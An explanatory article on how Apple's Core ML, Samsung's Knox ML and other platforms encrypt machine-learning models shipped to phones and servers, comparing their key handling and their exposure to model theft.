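# Platform-provided encryption of on-device AI models: Apple's Core ML and its counterparts

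## Why models on phones are encrypted, and where a readable copy can appear

Core ML is Apple's framework for running machine-learning models inside apps on iPhones, Macs and its other devices. Since 2020 it has let developers ship models encrypted. The device fetches the key from Apple's servers, and the operating system decrypts the model when the app loads it. Samsung runs a similar service, Knox ML, for its Android phones, and a few other vendors have their own schemes. In each case the platform company handles key management and decryption that app developers would otherwise do themselves.

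An encrypted model is the developer's property stored on someone else's phone, and the person the developer wants to keep out may well be the phone's owner. Ordinary phone encryption, by contrast, protects the owner's photos from a thief. How well model encryption can work depends mostly on where the key is stored and where the decrypted model ends up.

### Why the model is on the phone at all

An app can run a model on the user's phone instead of sending each photo or recording to a model on a server. According to Apple's developer documentation, the app then needs no network connection, keeps private data on the device, and responds quickly. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of Android apps, adds that developers benefit because users' phones take over computation that the developers' servers would otherwise do. Cost has since become a main selling point. In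 Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026), a talk on a newer framework, an engineer described apps running language models of up to 70 billion parameters "with no server and no cost per token".

InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes Core AI as the official successor to Core ML, although Apple still directs developers of decision trees and other non-neural models to Core ML. The topics in Apple's *Core AI* documentation do not include model encryption, so as far as Apple documents it, encryption remains a Core ML feature.

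The drawback is that every user receives a copy of the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, singles out theft of the entire model as easier to carry out on a device, because anyone with physical or privileged software access can copy the model from storage.

A thief mainly gets the weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a model's file and most of its value. Sun and colleagues report that the face-recognition company Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that let an app use its models offline. They estimate that building a model from scratch would cost about $772,000, nearly all of it an assumed year's salary for five engineers, though they call their financial analysis subjective. The security harm is harder to quantify. Banking and loan apps use "liveness" models to check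 that a real person is in front of the camera, and an attacker who holds such a model can search without time pressure for inputs that fool it. Sun and colleagues found one liveness model in 81 different apps.

### A file in an archive

iPhone apps are packaged as IPA files and Android apps as APK files. Both are ZIP archives, and the model is a file or folder inside. Unless the developer has protected it, anyone who obtains the package can unpack it and copy the model. Downloading the model separately after installation adds little protection. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (2021) treats Android models delivered this way as open to extraction too.

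Xcode, Apple's development software, compiles a developer's Core ML model into a folder ending in .mlmodelc, and the app contains this folder instead of the original model file. Compilation makes the model faster to run and less legible, but it hides very little. *Reverse Engineering Core ML*, written by the mobile machine-learning company Fritz AI before Apple offered encryption, examines one of these folders. One file described the network's layers, and another held the weights as ordinary floating-point numbers, in numbered sections that the layer descriptions referred to. These files were enough to rebuild a convolution layer, a standard component of image models, and Fritz AI judged that rebuilding the rest of the model would be tedious but possible.

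A thief may not need to understand the file to use it. Fritz AI's *Protecting Core ML Models* points out that another developer can load a copied folder through the same Core ML interface that the original app uses. Sun and colleagues likewise note that scrambling the descriptive text in an Android model slows down a reader, but an attacker can still reuse the model as a black box.

### What developers did before 2020

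Apple offered no protection for models at that time, and Fritz AI suggested some workarounds. A developer could rename the model folder to look like another resource and have the app change the name back when it ran. The developer could also leave layers out of the model and write them into the app's code, which made the file useless on its own but left most of the architecture open to inspection. Or the app could download the model at each launch and delete it before closing, though this required repeated downloads.

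The most serious suggestion was for developers to encrypt the model themselves. Fritz AI's sample code shows why this is harder than it looks. The decryption routine takes a passphrase, and the developer has to decide where the app gets it. A passphrase stored in the app is in the same archive as the model it protects. After decryption, the app can save the data and load it, which puts a plaintext model back on the phone's storage, where any code with access to it can read it.

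Apple's system, announced in June 2020, addresses both weaknesses. Apple told developers in a conference talk, *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), that the operating system would fetch and store the key for them, and that the decrypted model "only exists in memory". Android developers had no such general facility that year. Sun and colleagues wrote to twelve major vendors whose models had leaked, and five answered. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, one of which was waiting for hardware support.

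### At rest, in transit and in use

Apple promised in the talk that models would be "encrypted at rest and in transit", meaning while stored on the phone or a server and while moving between them. It made no claim about encryption in use, when the processor is working with the model.

A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of input numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W* and adds a list of offsets *b*:

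*y = Wx + b*

The multiplication gives the right answer only with the real values of *W*. A standard cipher turns the weights into bytes with no usable arithmetic relation to them, so multiplying the encrypted weights by *x* produces noise. The phone therefore has to decrypt the weights before the arithmetic starts.

One way to avoid exposing a readable copy is homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers that permit arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise an earlier survey that rates cryptographic methods of this sort as high in both security and computational overhead. The alternative is to decrypt the model as usual and run it in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read.

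### One model, from the developer's Mac to the chip

Apple's 2020 talk used a demonstration app that applies visual effects to pictures. The app's style-transfer model, FlowerStylizer, is an example of a model that ships inside the app package.

The developer's Mac holds the original model in readable form, with the model key saved next to it as a .mlmodelkey file. In Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, the developer enters the path of the key file in the build settings, so the machine that builds the app also needs the key. Xcode compiles the model, encrypts the result and puts only the encrypted version in the package.

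From there to the phone's storage, the model is unreadable to anyone without the key. Apple says its server generated the key and kept a copy, and its store distributes the package. The company therefore has both the encrypted model and a key to it, and developers who use the scheme are trusting Apple with both.

Apple says the compiled model stays encrypted in the phone's file system at all times. But after the app first loads the model, the phone also stores the key so that later launches work offline. The encrypted model and its key are then on the same device, so how well the stored model is protected depends on how well the operating system guards the key.

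The next stage is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and keeps programs separate. A file's contents normally pass through it on their way from storage to an app. Whether they are still encrypted at that point depends on which component decrypts them. Apple told developers only that Core ML decrypts the model "automatically".

A running app is a process, and the kernel gives each process its own memory that other apps cannot read. The obvious place to expect the decrypted FlowerStylizer is the memory of the app's process, since the app asks Core ML to load and run it. Apple's phrase about memory does not specify which process's memory. The location is clearer for models protected by developers' own encryption on Android, where Sun and colleagues found decrypted models in the memory of the apps that used them.

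Decrypted weights may also be copied beyond process memory. Core ML divides work between the main processor, the graphics processor (GPU) and the Neural Engine, the part of Apple's chips dedicated to neural networks. Each needs the weights, possibly rearranged to suit its circuits, and a rearranged copy is as sensitive as the original. Apple describes this step for its newer framework, Core AI, which "specializes" each model for the particular device, generates files for the processors involved and caches them on the phone. If an encrypted model went through a process like that, the cached version would need encryption too.

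### Memory that ordinary software cannot read

*Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes the Secure Enclave in Apple's devices as a subsystem with its own processor, designed to keep data safe even if an attacker has taken over the main kernel. It uses a reserved region of the device's memory. A hardware engine encrypts each block when it is written to that region and decrypts it when it is read back, so only ciphertext is available outside the Secure Enclave. Some of the Secure Enclave's keys never leave the encryption circuit, and even its own software can use them but cannot read them.

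That would be a good place to store a model key, but it would not protect the weights once a plaintext copy is in an app's memory. Apple's hardware does have a protected way to compute with secret data. On A14, M1 and later chips, the memory engine has a separate key for data that the Secure Enclave shares with a "Secure Neural Engine". Apple did not mention either component when it presented Core ML encryption.

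Hardware of this kind is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip whose memory the normal operating system cannot read. Many Android phones have one based on Arm's TrustZone. Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* documentation describes a small program, called a trusted applet, that helps retrieve the model key.

Running the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect it while in use, and researchers have tried for years to get close to that. *Amulet* (2025) describes the usual compromise, in which software loads the model into the TEE a portion at a time because trusted memory is too small for all of it. The constant transfers, with encryption and decryption each time, slow the model down. An earlier scheme, DarkneTZ, kept only some layers inside the TEE and left the rest unprotected. *MirageNet* (2026) assumes that an attacker can see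 everything outside the TEE and nothing inside it. It therefore keeps the keys and a minimum of computation inside; a key of a few bytes is much easier to protect than a running model of several gigabytes.

### Four attackers

An attacker who only downloads the app package has the archive but no special access to a running copy. Encryption at rest works best against this attacker, because unpacking the archive yields the model only as ciphertext. Sun and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of model encryption, accept that it prevents direct access to the model in a downloaded package.

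On an intact phone, a malicious app cannot read another app's model, even an unencrypted one, unless it exploits a flaw in the system. Apple confines every third-party app to a sandbox, with its own directory and no direct access to other apps' data, and the kernel keeps each app's memory separate.

It is much harder to protect a model from the owner of a jailbroken or rooted phone. Jailbreaking an iPhone or rooting an Android phone removes the operating system's limits, so the owner can inspect other apps' files and memory. The owner can also install the target app legitimately and let it decrypt its model as usual. Sun and colleagues used this kind of access in their experiments, deliberately with simple tools, and recovered plaintext models from many apps that had encrypted them. Core ML also runs on Macs, where Apple lets users run completely unsigned code, so an ordinary owner can gain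 privileged access more easily than on an iPhone.

The last attacker has the developer's key file and needs no access to a phone's memory. Apple suggests that developers share this file through their team's secure key repository, so the file is only as safe as that repository and the people who can read it. A departing employee could leak the file, or a badly configured build server could expose it.

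### Three things an attacker can gain

Reports that a model encryption scheme is "broken" can mean different things. The most serious break is a leaked key, because anyone with the key and the encrypted package can produce the plaintext weights. All users of an app normally receive the same encrypted model, so one leaked key decrypts every copy, along with any later version that the developer encrypts with it.

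Anyone who can read the memory that holds the decrypted weights can also copy them without the key. A thief can then run the model in another product, retrain it or study it for weaknesses, but has to extract the weights again when the developer ships a new model.

The third possibility is to run the model inside its own app, without obtaining the key or a readable copy. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, did this with an encrypted Core ML model. Pastuszak, a security consultant, could not extract the key from the iPhone or decrypt the file without it, but could choose the model's inputs and trigger predictions by controlling the running app. This access is tied to the app, but an attacker can still use it to collect enough answers over time to train an imitation, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues list as black-box model stealing. Encrypting the file does not prevent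 this, because the app has to be able to get answers from its own model.

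## What Apple documents: making the key, encrypting the model and loading it

Apple has published little about Core ML encryption. It introduced the feature in part of a 25-minute session at its 2020 developer conference, and an article in its developer documentation covers the build setting. Both explain how to turn encryption on, but readers have to infer how it works internally from the order of the steps and from what each party holds at the end of them.

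### Making the key

The developer opens a model in Xcode, clicks "Create Encryption Key" and selects a team, which is the developer account a company or individual uses to build and publish apps. The presenter, John Durant, told developers to choose the team they use to build the app. Xcode then requests a key from Apple's server and saves the returned copy as the .mlmodelkey file.

Pastuszak says the key is sent to Apple's server, whereas Apple says it starts there. In both accounts, Apple and the developer each end up with a copy, but in Apple's the developer has no say in how the key is made.

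The choice of team matters when customers' phones request the key. A developer's forum post, *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, quotes an error message with the advice to check that the key "was generated with correct team ID". Apple's server apparently organizes keys by team. Building the app requires only the key file on the Mac, so a contractor who created the key under a private account could presumably build the client's app without any warning, and the mistake would show up only when the model failed to load.

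### Encrypting the compiled model

Xcode encrypts the compiled model and leaves the original .mlmodel file on the developer's Mac unchanged. Encryption can happen at two points.

Xcode encrypts a model at every build if the model ships inside the app. Apple's documentation describes encryption as a per-model setting, so one app can contain both encrypted and unencrypted models. In Durant's demonstration app, FlowerStylizer and a second model that recognises flowers each had their own key.

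If a model is delivered separately from the app, Xcode packs the compiled model into a file called a model archive. If a key file is next to the model, Xcode automatically selects the key and encrypts the archive's contents.

Encryption is optional in both cases. According to the accepted answer in the Apple forum thread *Can I use both cloud deploy and encryption at same time*, uploading a model to Apple's cloud does not encrypt it unless the developer ticks an "Encrypt model" option.

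### Loading the model for the first time

An app loads an encrypted model through Core ML in the same way as any other model, and the developer writes no decryption code. The operating system fetches the key, and the app receives either a working model or an error. The app's code therefore doesn't need to contain a passphrase that a thief could find.

An app needs a network connection the first time it loads an encrypted model. Previously, apps could load models immediately. Apple added a loading call that lets the app keep running while it waits for the key, and said it would deprecate the old default. If the key does not arrive, Core ML returns the error modelKeyFetch. Apple's sample code treats this as a network failure, and Durant suggested telling the user to connect or try again later.

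Installing the app does not fetch the key. In the forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a developer pointed out that a user who downloads an app at home and first opens it somewhere without a signal has the model but cannot use it. The developer asked whether the phone could fetch the key at installation instead. The accepted reply offered only the workaround of loading the encrypted model as soon as the user first opens the app.

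The phone keeps the key after that first load, so Core ML should not need to request it again, though developers' failure reports suggest that it sometimes does. This is convenient for users, but it gives Apple's server no regular opportunity to refuse a request. In the session, Apple mentioned no expiry date for a stored key and no way for a developer to withdraw one.

### Delivery through Model Deployment

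The same session introduced Core ML Model Deployment, a service for sending models to phones without updating the app. The developer uploaded model archives to a web dashboard and grouped them into collections, so that models that work together would arrive together. The app requested a collection by name. The first request made the system download the models in the background and register for future versions.

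| | Model inside the app | Model sent through Model Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| When Xcode encrypts it | At every build | When it creates the archive |
| How it reaches the phone | With the app, from the App Store | By background download, at a time the system chooses |
| How the developer replaces it | With a new version of the app | With a new deployment |
| Different models for different devices | The developer has to bundle them all | The developer can set rules, such as one model for iPads only |
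| What the first use needs from the network | The key | The model and the key |

Both routes use the same encryption. After the system downloads a deployed model, it puts the compiled version in the app's container, which is the app's private storage area. From then on, the deployed model is much like a bundled one, an encrypted folder in storage whose key the operating system keeps.

Before the download, a deployed model has the advantage of not being in the app package, so someone who obtains only the package does not get the model. Developers could easily lose this advantage. Apple advised them to have a fallback for when the download fails, and its demonstration app fell back on a bundled copy of the model. If a developer encrypted the archive but forgot to encrypt the bundled copy, a thief could take the unencrypted copy from the package.

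Model Deployment is no longer a sensible choice for a new app. Apple's *MLModelCollection*, the reference page for the code that apps use to reach the service, lists that code as available from iOS 14.0 to 17.4. Developers call such an interface deprecated, meaning that existing apps can usually keep using it for a while but new ones should not adopt it. The date is uncertain, because the page of the same name for the .NET bindings, which let programmers write iPhone apps in Microsoft's languages, marks the same code as obsolete from iOS 16.4. That page directs developers to ordinary downloads or to Background Assets, Apple's general system for fetching an app's files separately from the app.

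The documentation shows that Apple has retired the app's side of Model Deployment, but not whether Apple's servers still deliver models to older apps. *Core ML updates*, Apple's list of notable changes to the framework, does not mention Model Deployment, and its latest entry is from June 2024.

The retirement left a gap for developers who want to deliver an encrypted model separately from the app. Apple had presented the archive as the format for this, and the deprecated class was the way to open it. In *How to consume an mlarchive in app without MLModelCollection*, a developer who had already created archives for another cloud service asked how to load one without the class, because bundling the model would make the app too large. Background Assets can deliver the files, which, in Apple's description, developers host on their own servers and can change at any time. But Apple's current article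 on encryption covers only models built into the app. The article carries no deprecation notice, so the documented process still applies to those models.

### One key for every customer

The session describes only one key, which Apple's server sends to both Xcode and the phones, although Apple calls it an encryption key on the developer's Mac and a decryption key on the phone. The .mlmodelkey file is therefore enough to decrypt the model as well as encrypt it.

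Apple could have used public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts and a different key decrypts. The developer's machines could then have held only the encrypting key, and a thief who stole it could not have decrypted any models with it.

Every customer needs the same key because Xcode encrypts the model during the build, before anyone has downloaded the app, and so cannot tailor the encryption to a particular phone. Apple may well encrypt the key separately for each phone when sending it, and "securely fetches" could mean something like this. That would protect the key in transit, but every phone would still end up with the same key.

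Keeping the key file on the machine that builds the app adds little risk, because the original model has to be there too and a thief who gets in can copy it directly. The key file is a greater risk in places without the original model, such as the team's key repository, a backup or an old laptop. Anyone who finds the key file there can get the encrypted model by downloading the app like any customer.

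Creating a new key for the next release stops a leaked one from opening future versions, but it does not protect the releases already out. Deleting the old key from Apple's server would not help either, because a thief with the key file does not need the server. The deletion would probably just lock out honest customers who had installed the old version but not yet loaded the model.

### What Apple promises

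Apple says that the model is encrypted at rest and in transit, and that the decrypted model "only exists in memory". In 2020 it also claimed that the compiled model in the phone's file system "remains encrypted at all times" and that the operating system "securely fetches and securely stores" the key.

The claim about transit is the easiest to accept, because Xcode encrypts the model before it leaves the developer's Mac. The model therefore stays secret on the way to the phone even if the connection is insecure. Together, the claims about the file system and memory rule out a shortcut that developers might take in their own encryption schemes, which is to save a decrypted file and load the model from there. An outsider can test these claims by looking for a readable copy in the phone's storage.

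The claim about the key is much vaguer, because "securely" could mean several things. The phone might keep the key in a file that only system software can open. It might encrypt the key with another key that belongs to the Secure Enclave. Or the Secure Enclave might use the key without releasing it to the main processor. Someone who controls the main operating system of a jailbroken phone could probably get the key in the first case, but would find it much harder in the last. Neither the session nor the article specifies which method Apple uses.

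Neither source names the cipher or the key length, though outsiders have since worked them out by inspection. This is probably the least worrying omission, because the security of a well-designed cipher does not depend on hiding which cipher it is, and few real systems fail because someone breaks the mathematics.

More importantly, the session did not describe how a phone shows that it is entitled to a key. The server has to give the key to millions of strangers' devices but refuse a thief's computer that imitates one. Presumably Apple checks something about the device, the app or both. If it checked only the team and the name of the model, anyone who knew those could get the key, and the encryption would give very little protection.

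Apple also does not document whether the decrypted model is in the memory of the app's own process or in that of a separate system process that does the work for the app. It also does not document whether Core ML decrypts the whole model at once or piece by piece as the processor needs it, but Apple's published kernel source gives better evidence on this second question.

Apple's material does not mention jailbroken phones. A cautious system might refuse to issue keys to a phone it could tell was jailbroken, as some banking apps refuse to run on one. Apple has not claimed that Core ML does this, so developers should assume it does not, especially since the session promoted the feature mainly as a convenience that spared them from "having to set up your own hosting and key management".

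The latest edition of Apple's platform security guide, from January 2026, describes the Secure Enclave and the Secure Neural Engine without linking them to Core ML's model keys or to encrypted models, so it is unclear whether Core ML uses that hardware.

### Core AI has no documented encryption

Apple introduced Core AI in June 2026. It runs on version 27 of Apple's operating systems and has its own format, .aimodel, which is a folder rather than a single file. According to Ultralytics' *Apple Core AI Export*, the .aimodel that Ultralytics' tools produce from a vision model contains the model program, a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) and a metadata file.

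Much of the Core AI process resembles Core ML's. According to Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI*, the developer adds the .aimodel to an Xcode project or has the app download it. The app gives Core AI the model's location, and the framework specializes the model for the device before the app runs it. The developer does not create a key, set an encryption flag or handle a failed key request in any of these steps.

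Apple's overview of the framework, its reference page on the cache for specialized models and its June 2026 talk for app developers also describe no encryption for Core AI models. Apple may have something in place that it has not written about, but developers have no documented way to turn encryption on.

The examples in Apple's talk *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026) may help to explain why. The presenter built a language-learning app around two open models, SAM 3 for cutting objects out of photographs and Qwen for writing vocabulary cards. Anyone can download these models, so hiding them would be pointless. The talk paid much more attention to their size. They added over 1 GB to the app, so the presenter moved them to Background Assets so that only interested users would download them. Core AI's tools can also compile a model on the developer's Mac before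 it ships, but Apple presents this as a way to shorten the first load, not as protection.

A company that has trained its own valuable model has a harder choice, because Apple is steering developers of neural networks towards Core AI. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session, an engineer said that Apple was asking everyone who works with neural networks to use the new framework. But engineers at another session that month, Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), stressed that Core ML was still supported and that nobody had to leave it, although they too recommended Core AI for generative models. A developer can therefore still choose Core ML for its encryption, but has to give up Core AI's newer features and go against Apple's general advice.

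Such a developer could encrypt an .aimodel independently for the download, but the app would have to write a readable copy to the phone's storage before loading it, because the documented loading call takes the location of a model in storage. The app could delete that copy once Core AI had finished specializing it, but would have to write it out again after each operating system update. In the forum thread *Specialized models across OS updates*, an Apple engineer confirmed that every update, even a minor one, invalidates the specialized version, and that Core AI needs the source model to make another.

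The cached specialized version is also a concern, because it has to contain the weights. According to Apple's *AIModelCache* page, a cache belongs to a single app by default, though several apps from one developer can share one. The page describes controls for deleting entries and setting how long the system keeps them, but it does not mention encrypting them.

An app may not even be able to delete everything that Core AI derives from its model. In autumn 2026, a team that had moved a large image generator from Core ML to Core AI reported on the Apple Developer Forums that a cache of Neural Engine programs remained on iPhones after the app gave the instruction to clear its cache, and even after the app was deleted. The team was complaining about a bug that made updated models run with old data, and did not examine whether this cache contained weights, which anyone designing encryption for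 Core AI would need to know.

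## What Samsung and other vendors document

Samsung disclosed far more about Knox ML than Apple has about Core ML. Samsung's white paper names the ciphers and traces each key from Samsung's servers to the phone. Samsung has since withdrawn the service, but the design still shows how one phone maker resolved questions that Apple leaves open.

### How Knox ML wraps a model

The developer encrypts the model on a desktop computer. According to Samsung's *Knox ML Encryption Tool* page, the tool needs the model, a version number and a list of the apps that may use the model. It produces a single package, the wrapped model, containing the encrypted model and metadata. The metadata includes the model's identifier and version, and a policy on which apps may load it.

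The tool encrypts with the public half of a key pair that Samsung calls the Model Origin Key. This half comes with the tool and cannot decrypt anything. The private half starts out in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine for storing keys, and Samsung sends it only to phones that pass a check. If a Knox developer's old laptop doesn't have the original model on it, a thief should find nothing there that can decrypt the package. Core ML uses a single key for both encryption and decryption.

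For each package the tool generates a random Model Root Key, encrypts it with the public half of the Model Origin Key and puts the result in the package. It then derives two more keys from the Root Key with HMAC-SHA256, a standard function that mixes a secret with other data and returns 256 random-looking bits:

*Model Decryption Key = HMAC-SHA256(Model Root Key, salt, constant A)*

*Model Validation Key = HMAC-SHA256(Model Root Key, salt, constant B)*

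The salt is a random value that the tool generates for the package. Both lines use the same salt, so the resulting keys differ only because the constants, two fixed strings, differ. Samsung does not publish the strings or the order in which the function combines its inputs. HMAC takes one key and one message, so the Root Key is probably the key, with the salt and the string joined together as the message. Because the function is one-way, someone who obtains the Decryption Key cannot use it to calculate the Root Key or the Validation Key.

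The Model Decryption Key encrypts and decrypts the weights using AES-256 in GCM mode, which both hides data and detects changes to it. The tool splits a large model into blocks so that the phone can decrypt several at once. GCM's check covers each block's position as well as its contents, so an attacker can't rearrange blocks unnoticed. The key serves the same purpose as Core ML's model key, which a developer can use for years. Every package gets a new Model Decryption Key, however, so a stolen one decrypts only one version of one model.

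The Model Validation Key protects the policy:

*authentication code = HMAC-SHA256(Model Validation Key, metadata)*

If an attacker adds an app to the permitted list, the code in the package no longer matches the metadata, so the phone does not decrypt the model. The attacker cannot calculate a new code without the Root Key. They could invent a new Root Key, encrypt it with the public half of the Model Origin Key, and produce a valid code for the altered policy, but the phone would then derive the wrong Decryption Key and fail to open the model.

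That argument depends on how the phone gets the Decryption Key, and the white paper is inconsistent about this. In its description of the metadata, the package includes an encrypted copy of the Decryption Key. Elsewhere, the package carries the encrypted Root Key, and the phone derives the Decryption Key from it. If the package did carry the Decryption Key separately, an attacker might be able to move it into a package with a new policy. In Samsung Knox's account of loading, the phone derives the key, so the metadata entry is probably a mistake.

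The most valuable secret in the scheme is the private half of the Model Origin Key. Samsung ships the public half with the tool, so many developers presumably use the same key, and anyone with the private half, including Samsung, could open all of their packages. The metadata includes a reference to the matching Origin Key, which suggests that Samsung could introduce a new key after a leak, but packages already in circulation would remain exposed.

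### How the phone gets the key

During a one-time initialization on each phone, a system component, the Knox ML Service, contacts Samsung's key server. The server requires a valid result from Knox Attestation, Samsung's system for proving remotely that a phone's software is intact. It then sends the private half of the Model Origin Key over an encrypted connection to the Knox ML Trusted Applet in the phone's TEE. The server also encrypts this private key separately, using a key that must come from a valid Device Root Key, a secret belonging to the phone's hardware. Ordinary Android software should therefore have access only to ciphertext during the transfer.

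Apple has not described a comparable check for Core ML. A Knox phone with its Origin Key can presumably also open any wrapped model offline, whereas Core ML has to request a key separately for each new model.

### Where the decrypted model goes

To run a model, the app opens a session, which the Knox ML Service ties to that app's process. The app then passes the model package to the service, which checks the app against the policy. The app's package name, developer signing key and version number must all match an entry in the policy.

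The signing key matters because anyone can build an Android app with another app's name. Samsung's *Knox ML Encryption Tool Revision* page lists a hash of each app's signing certificate as a requirement from version 1.1 of the tool, so the first version apparently did not require one. The minimum version number lets a developer block old releases of the app that have a known flaw. But the policy is stored inside the package, so a new policy does not apply to older packages.

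If the app passes, the service calls the trusted applet, which decrypts the Root Key, checks the authentication code and derives the Decryption Key. The applet then returns the Decryption Key to the Knox ML Service, outside the TEE. The service decrypts the model and passes it to the hardware that will run it. According to Samsung's *Knox SDK for Model Protection deployment*, the app can choose the main processor, the graphics processor, a neural processor or a signal processor.

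The TEE therefore protects the Origin Key but not the model in use. The plaintext model is in the Knox ML Service's memory, in memory that the service shares with other system services, and in whatever memory the chosen processor uses. Samsung's *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* page states that a plain model is "never stored on the device", which has to refer to the phone's storage, not its memory.

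The app's own process is not on that list. The app sends inputs to the service and gets outputs back, so it doesn't need to hold the weights. This improves on the Android apps that Sun and colleagues examined, which decrypted their models in their own memory. Someone who takes over a Knox app through a bug in its code can query the model, but still has to break into a system service to copy it.

Samsung acknowledges that an app on the permitted list can send the model any number of inputs, so protection against imitation depends on the integrity of the apps the developer chose.

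When the app closes the session, the service clears the model from its own memory and from the memory it shares with other services. It also instructs the accelerators to delete their copies. Samsung warns, however, that model data can remain for a while in a graphics processor's unallocated memory.

### What rooting the phone changes

Owners often root a phone by replacing part of its firmware. Knox ML has two defences against this. A phone with altered firmware should fail Knox Attestation, and then the key server sends it nothing. If the phone received the Origin Key before the owner altered the firmware, the trusted applet relies on Samsung's Trusted Boot process, which makes the keys available only when the phone has started with trusted firmware, so the owner cannot open the encrypted package.

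Samsung's published design protects the model well against a modified phone, but much less well against an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw while the phone is running. In that attack, the firmware is still genuine when the phone starts, so a check at startup has nothing to detect. With control of the kernel, the attacker could probably read the Knox ML Service's memory and take either the Decryption Key or the decrypted weights. The attacker might also bypass the list of permitted apps, because the comparison of apps with the policy happens outside the TEE. Samsung's documents do not cover this case.

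### Samsung has withdrawn Knox ML

Samsung introduced Knox ML in 2021 for one phone, the Galaxy XCover Pro, and later extended it to flagship models such as the Galaxy S21. In its end-of-support notice, Samsung announced that it was discontinuing the service with Android 15 and Knox 3.11, which was released in February 2025 according to Samsung's *Knox SDK 3.11 release notes* (2025). Developers can no longer download the encryption tool, and Android 15 and later versions do not include the programming interface. Samsung gave no reason in the notice and named no replacement.

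Samsung still updates the wider Knox developer kit and published the *Knox SDK 3.14 release notes* (2026) in August 2026. It has also left the old instructions online, including the *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* page, which lists supported phones and model formats as if a developer could start today.

An app that depended on Knox ML cannot load its wrapped model on a phone with Android 15, because only Knox ML can decrypt the package. Its developer has to supply the model in another form. Older phones that already have the Origin Key may keep working, though Samsung has told developers to stop using the interface. Whether a phone can still initialize depends on the key server, which the notice does not mention. A format that only the platform can open depends on the platform company's continued support, and developers who used Apple's Model Deployment had a milder version of this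 problem.

### Unity and Microsoft leave the key to the developer

The Unity game engine includes Sentis, a library for running models inside games. Unity's *Changelog* (2026) records that the library was called Inference Engine until October 2025. Unity's *Encrypt a model* page explains how to save and load an encrypted model, but Unity supplies neither the key nor the cipher.

The developer creates a stream, a channel through which a program reads or writes data a little at a time, and attaches an encryption routine to it. Unity's library writes the model into the stream, and the routine encrypts the data on its way to the file. To load the model, the library reads decrypted data directly from the stream, so the app never has to save a plaintext file. Fritz AI's early workaround for Core ML had the weakness of requiring such a file.

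Unity's sample code uses AES and takes the key as an argument, but doesn't show where a finished game should get it. Hiding the key in the game has the same problem as Fritz AI's passphrase, and fetching it from a server requires the developer to build that server and decide which requests to trust. In either case, the key and the plaintext model end up in the game's process memory. Unity claims only that someone without the key cannot read the model "from disk", which accurately describes the protection.

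Microsoft's approach on Windows is nearly the same. The tutorial *Use encrypted models with Windows ML* suggests keeping the model encrypted on disk, decrypting it in memory and passing it as a stream to Windows ML, the Windows framework that runs models in apps. Microsoft adds that its interfaces "do not provide machine learning encryption service" and that it accepts no responsibility for any loss. The current version of Windows ML also runs developers' own models, and Microsoft's overview directs developers to tools for converting other formats to ONNX. Microsoft appears to offer no service that issues keys for those models.

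### Google delivers models and isolates code

Google does not appear to offer third-party apps an equivalent of Core ML encryption either. Its closest product, *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, is for delivering models. Developers can upload models with an app in "AI packs" of up to 1.5 GB each. Google Play hosts the packs, sends different versions to different phones and downloads only the parts that have changed. Apple's Model Deployment offered roughly the same conveniences.

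The Play guide includes no step for encrypting a model or obtaining a key. A pack that Google Play downloads after installation goes into the app's internal storage, where the app opens the model as an ordinary file. Google says that models delivered this way should be used only by the developer's own apps, but this instruction to developers does not prevent theft. Google's *Use LiteRT on Android* page, which introduces Google's software for running custom models, covers speed and hardware support and also does not mention encryption.

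Android has a component that could protect a model in use, but a developer would have to build the rest. Google's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* describes protected virtual machines, which are small, separate systems running alongside Android on the same phone. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel, isolates their memory from Android. Google says that even an attacker who has taken over Android cannot read it.

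Protecting models was one reason for building the framework. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022) session list machine learning among the intended uses and call for isolation that holds even if the kernel has a flaw. Knox ML looks weakest against attacks that exploit such a flaw. The slides describe TrustZone, the usual basis for a TEE on Android phones, as "too privileged and fragmented". *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026) adds that phone makers are reluctant to let outside developers put code there at all, because a bug in trusted code endangers everything else that relies on it.

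A protected virtual machine can also prove to a remote server which code it is running. A developer could therefore have a server release the model key only to a genuine virtual machine, which would decrypt and run the model. The developer would have to write and operate that server. Google's interfaces for these machines are also optional, so not every Android phone has them.

Moving an existing app into a virtual machine is also awkward. Farina and colleagues examined TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for running models on phones, and found that about 36% of its native functions (the fast, compiled ones that do the heavy computation) call the app's Java code. Those calls fail inside a virtual machine because the Java code is still outside. *AnBridge* forwards the calls across the boundary and leaves the Java objects where they are. On a Pixel 7 Pro, this increased delay by 2–5% in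 network tests and by 14% in a test that displayed images.

Those figures measure the overhead of calls out of the virtual machine and give little indication of how fast a large model would run inside it. Farina and colleagues' design also does not try to address several attacks, including theft of a model through its answers.

### Qualcomm decrypts on the accelerator

Qualcomm designed the model protection on its Cloud AI 100, a plug-in card for servers rather than phones, to work without trusting any of the host's operating system. Qualcomm's *Model IP* guide treats the model's owner, a Qualcomm cloud service and the card as trusted, and the host computer, including the card's driver, as untrusted.

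The owner creates a 128-bit AES key on a separate, trusted machine and uses it to encrypt the sensitive parts of the compiled program that the card will run. The card generates a key pair for the current session and sends the public key to the owner in an attestation report, which is evidence that the key comes from a genuine card. The owner encrypts the AES key with this public key and adds it to the program. The host can then load the program onto the card but cannot read the protected parts, which the card decrypts in its own memory.

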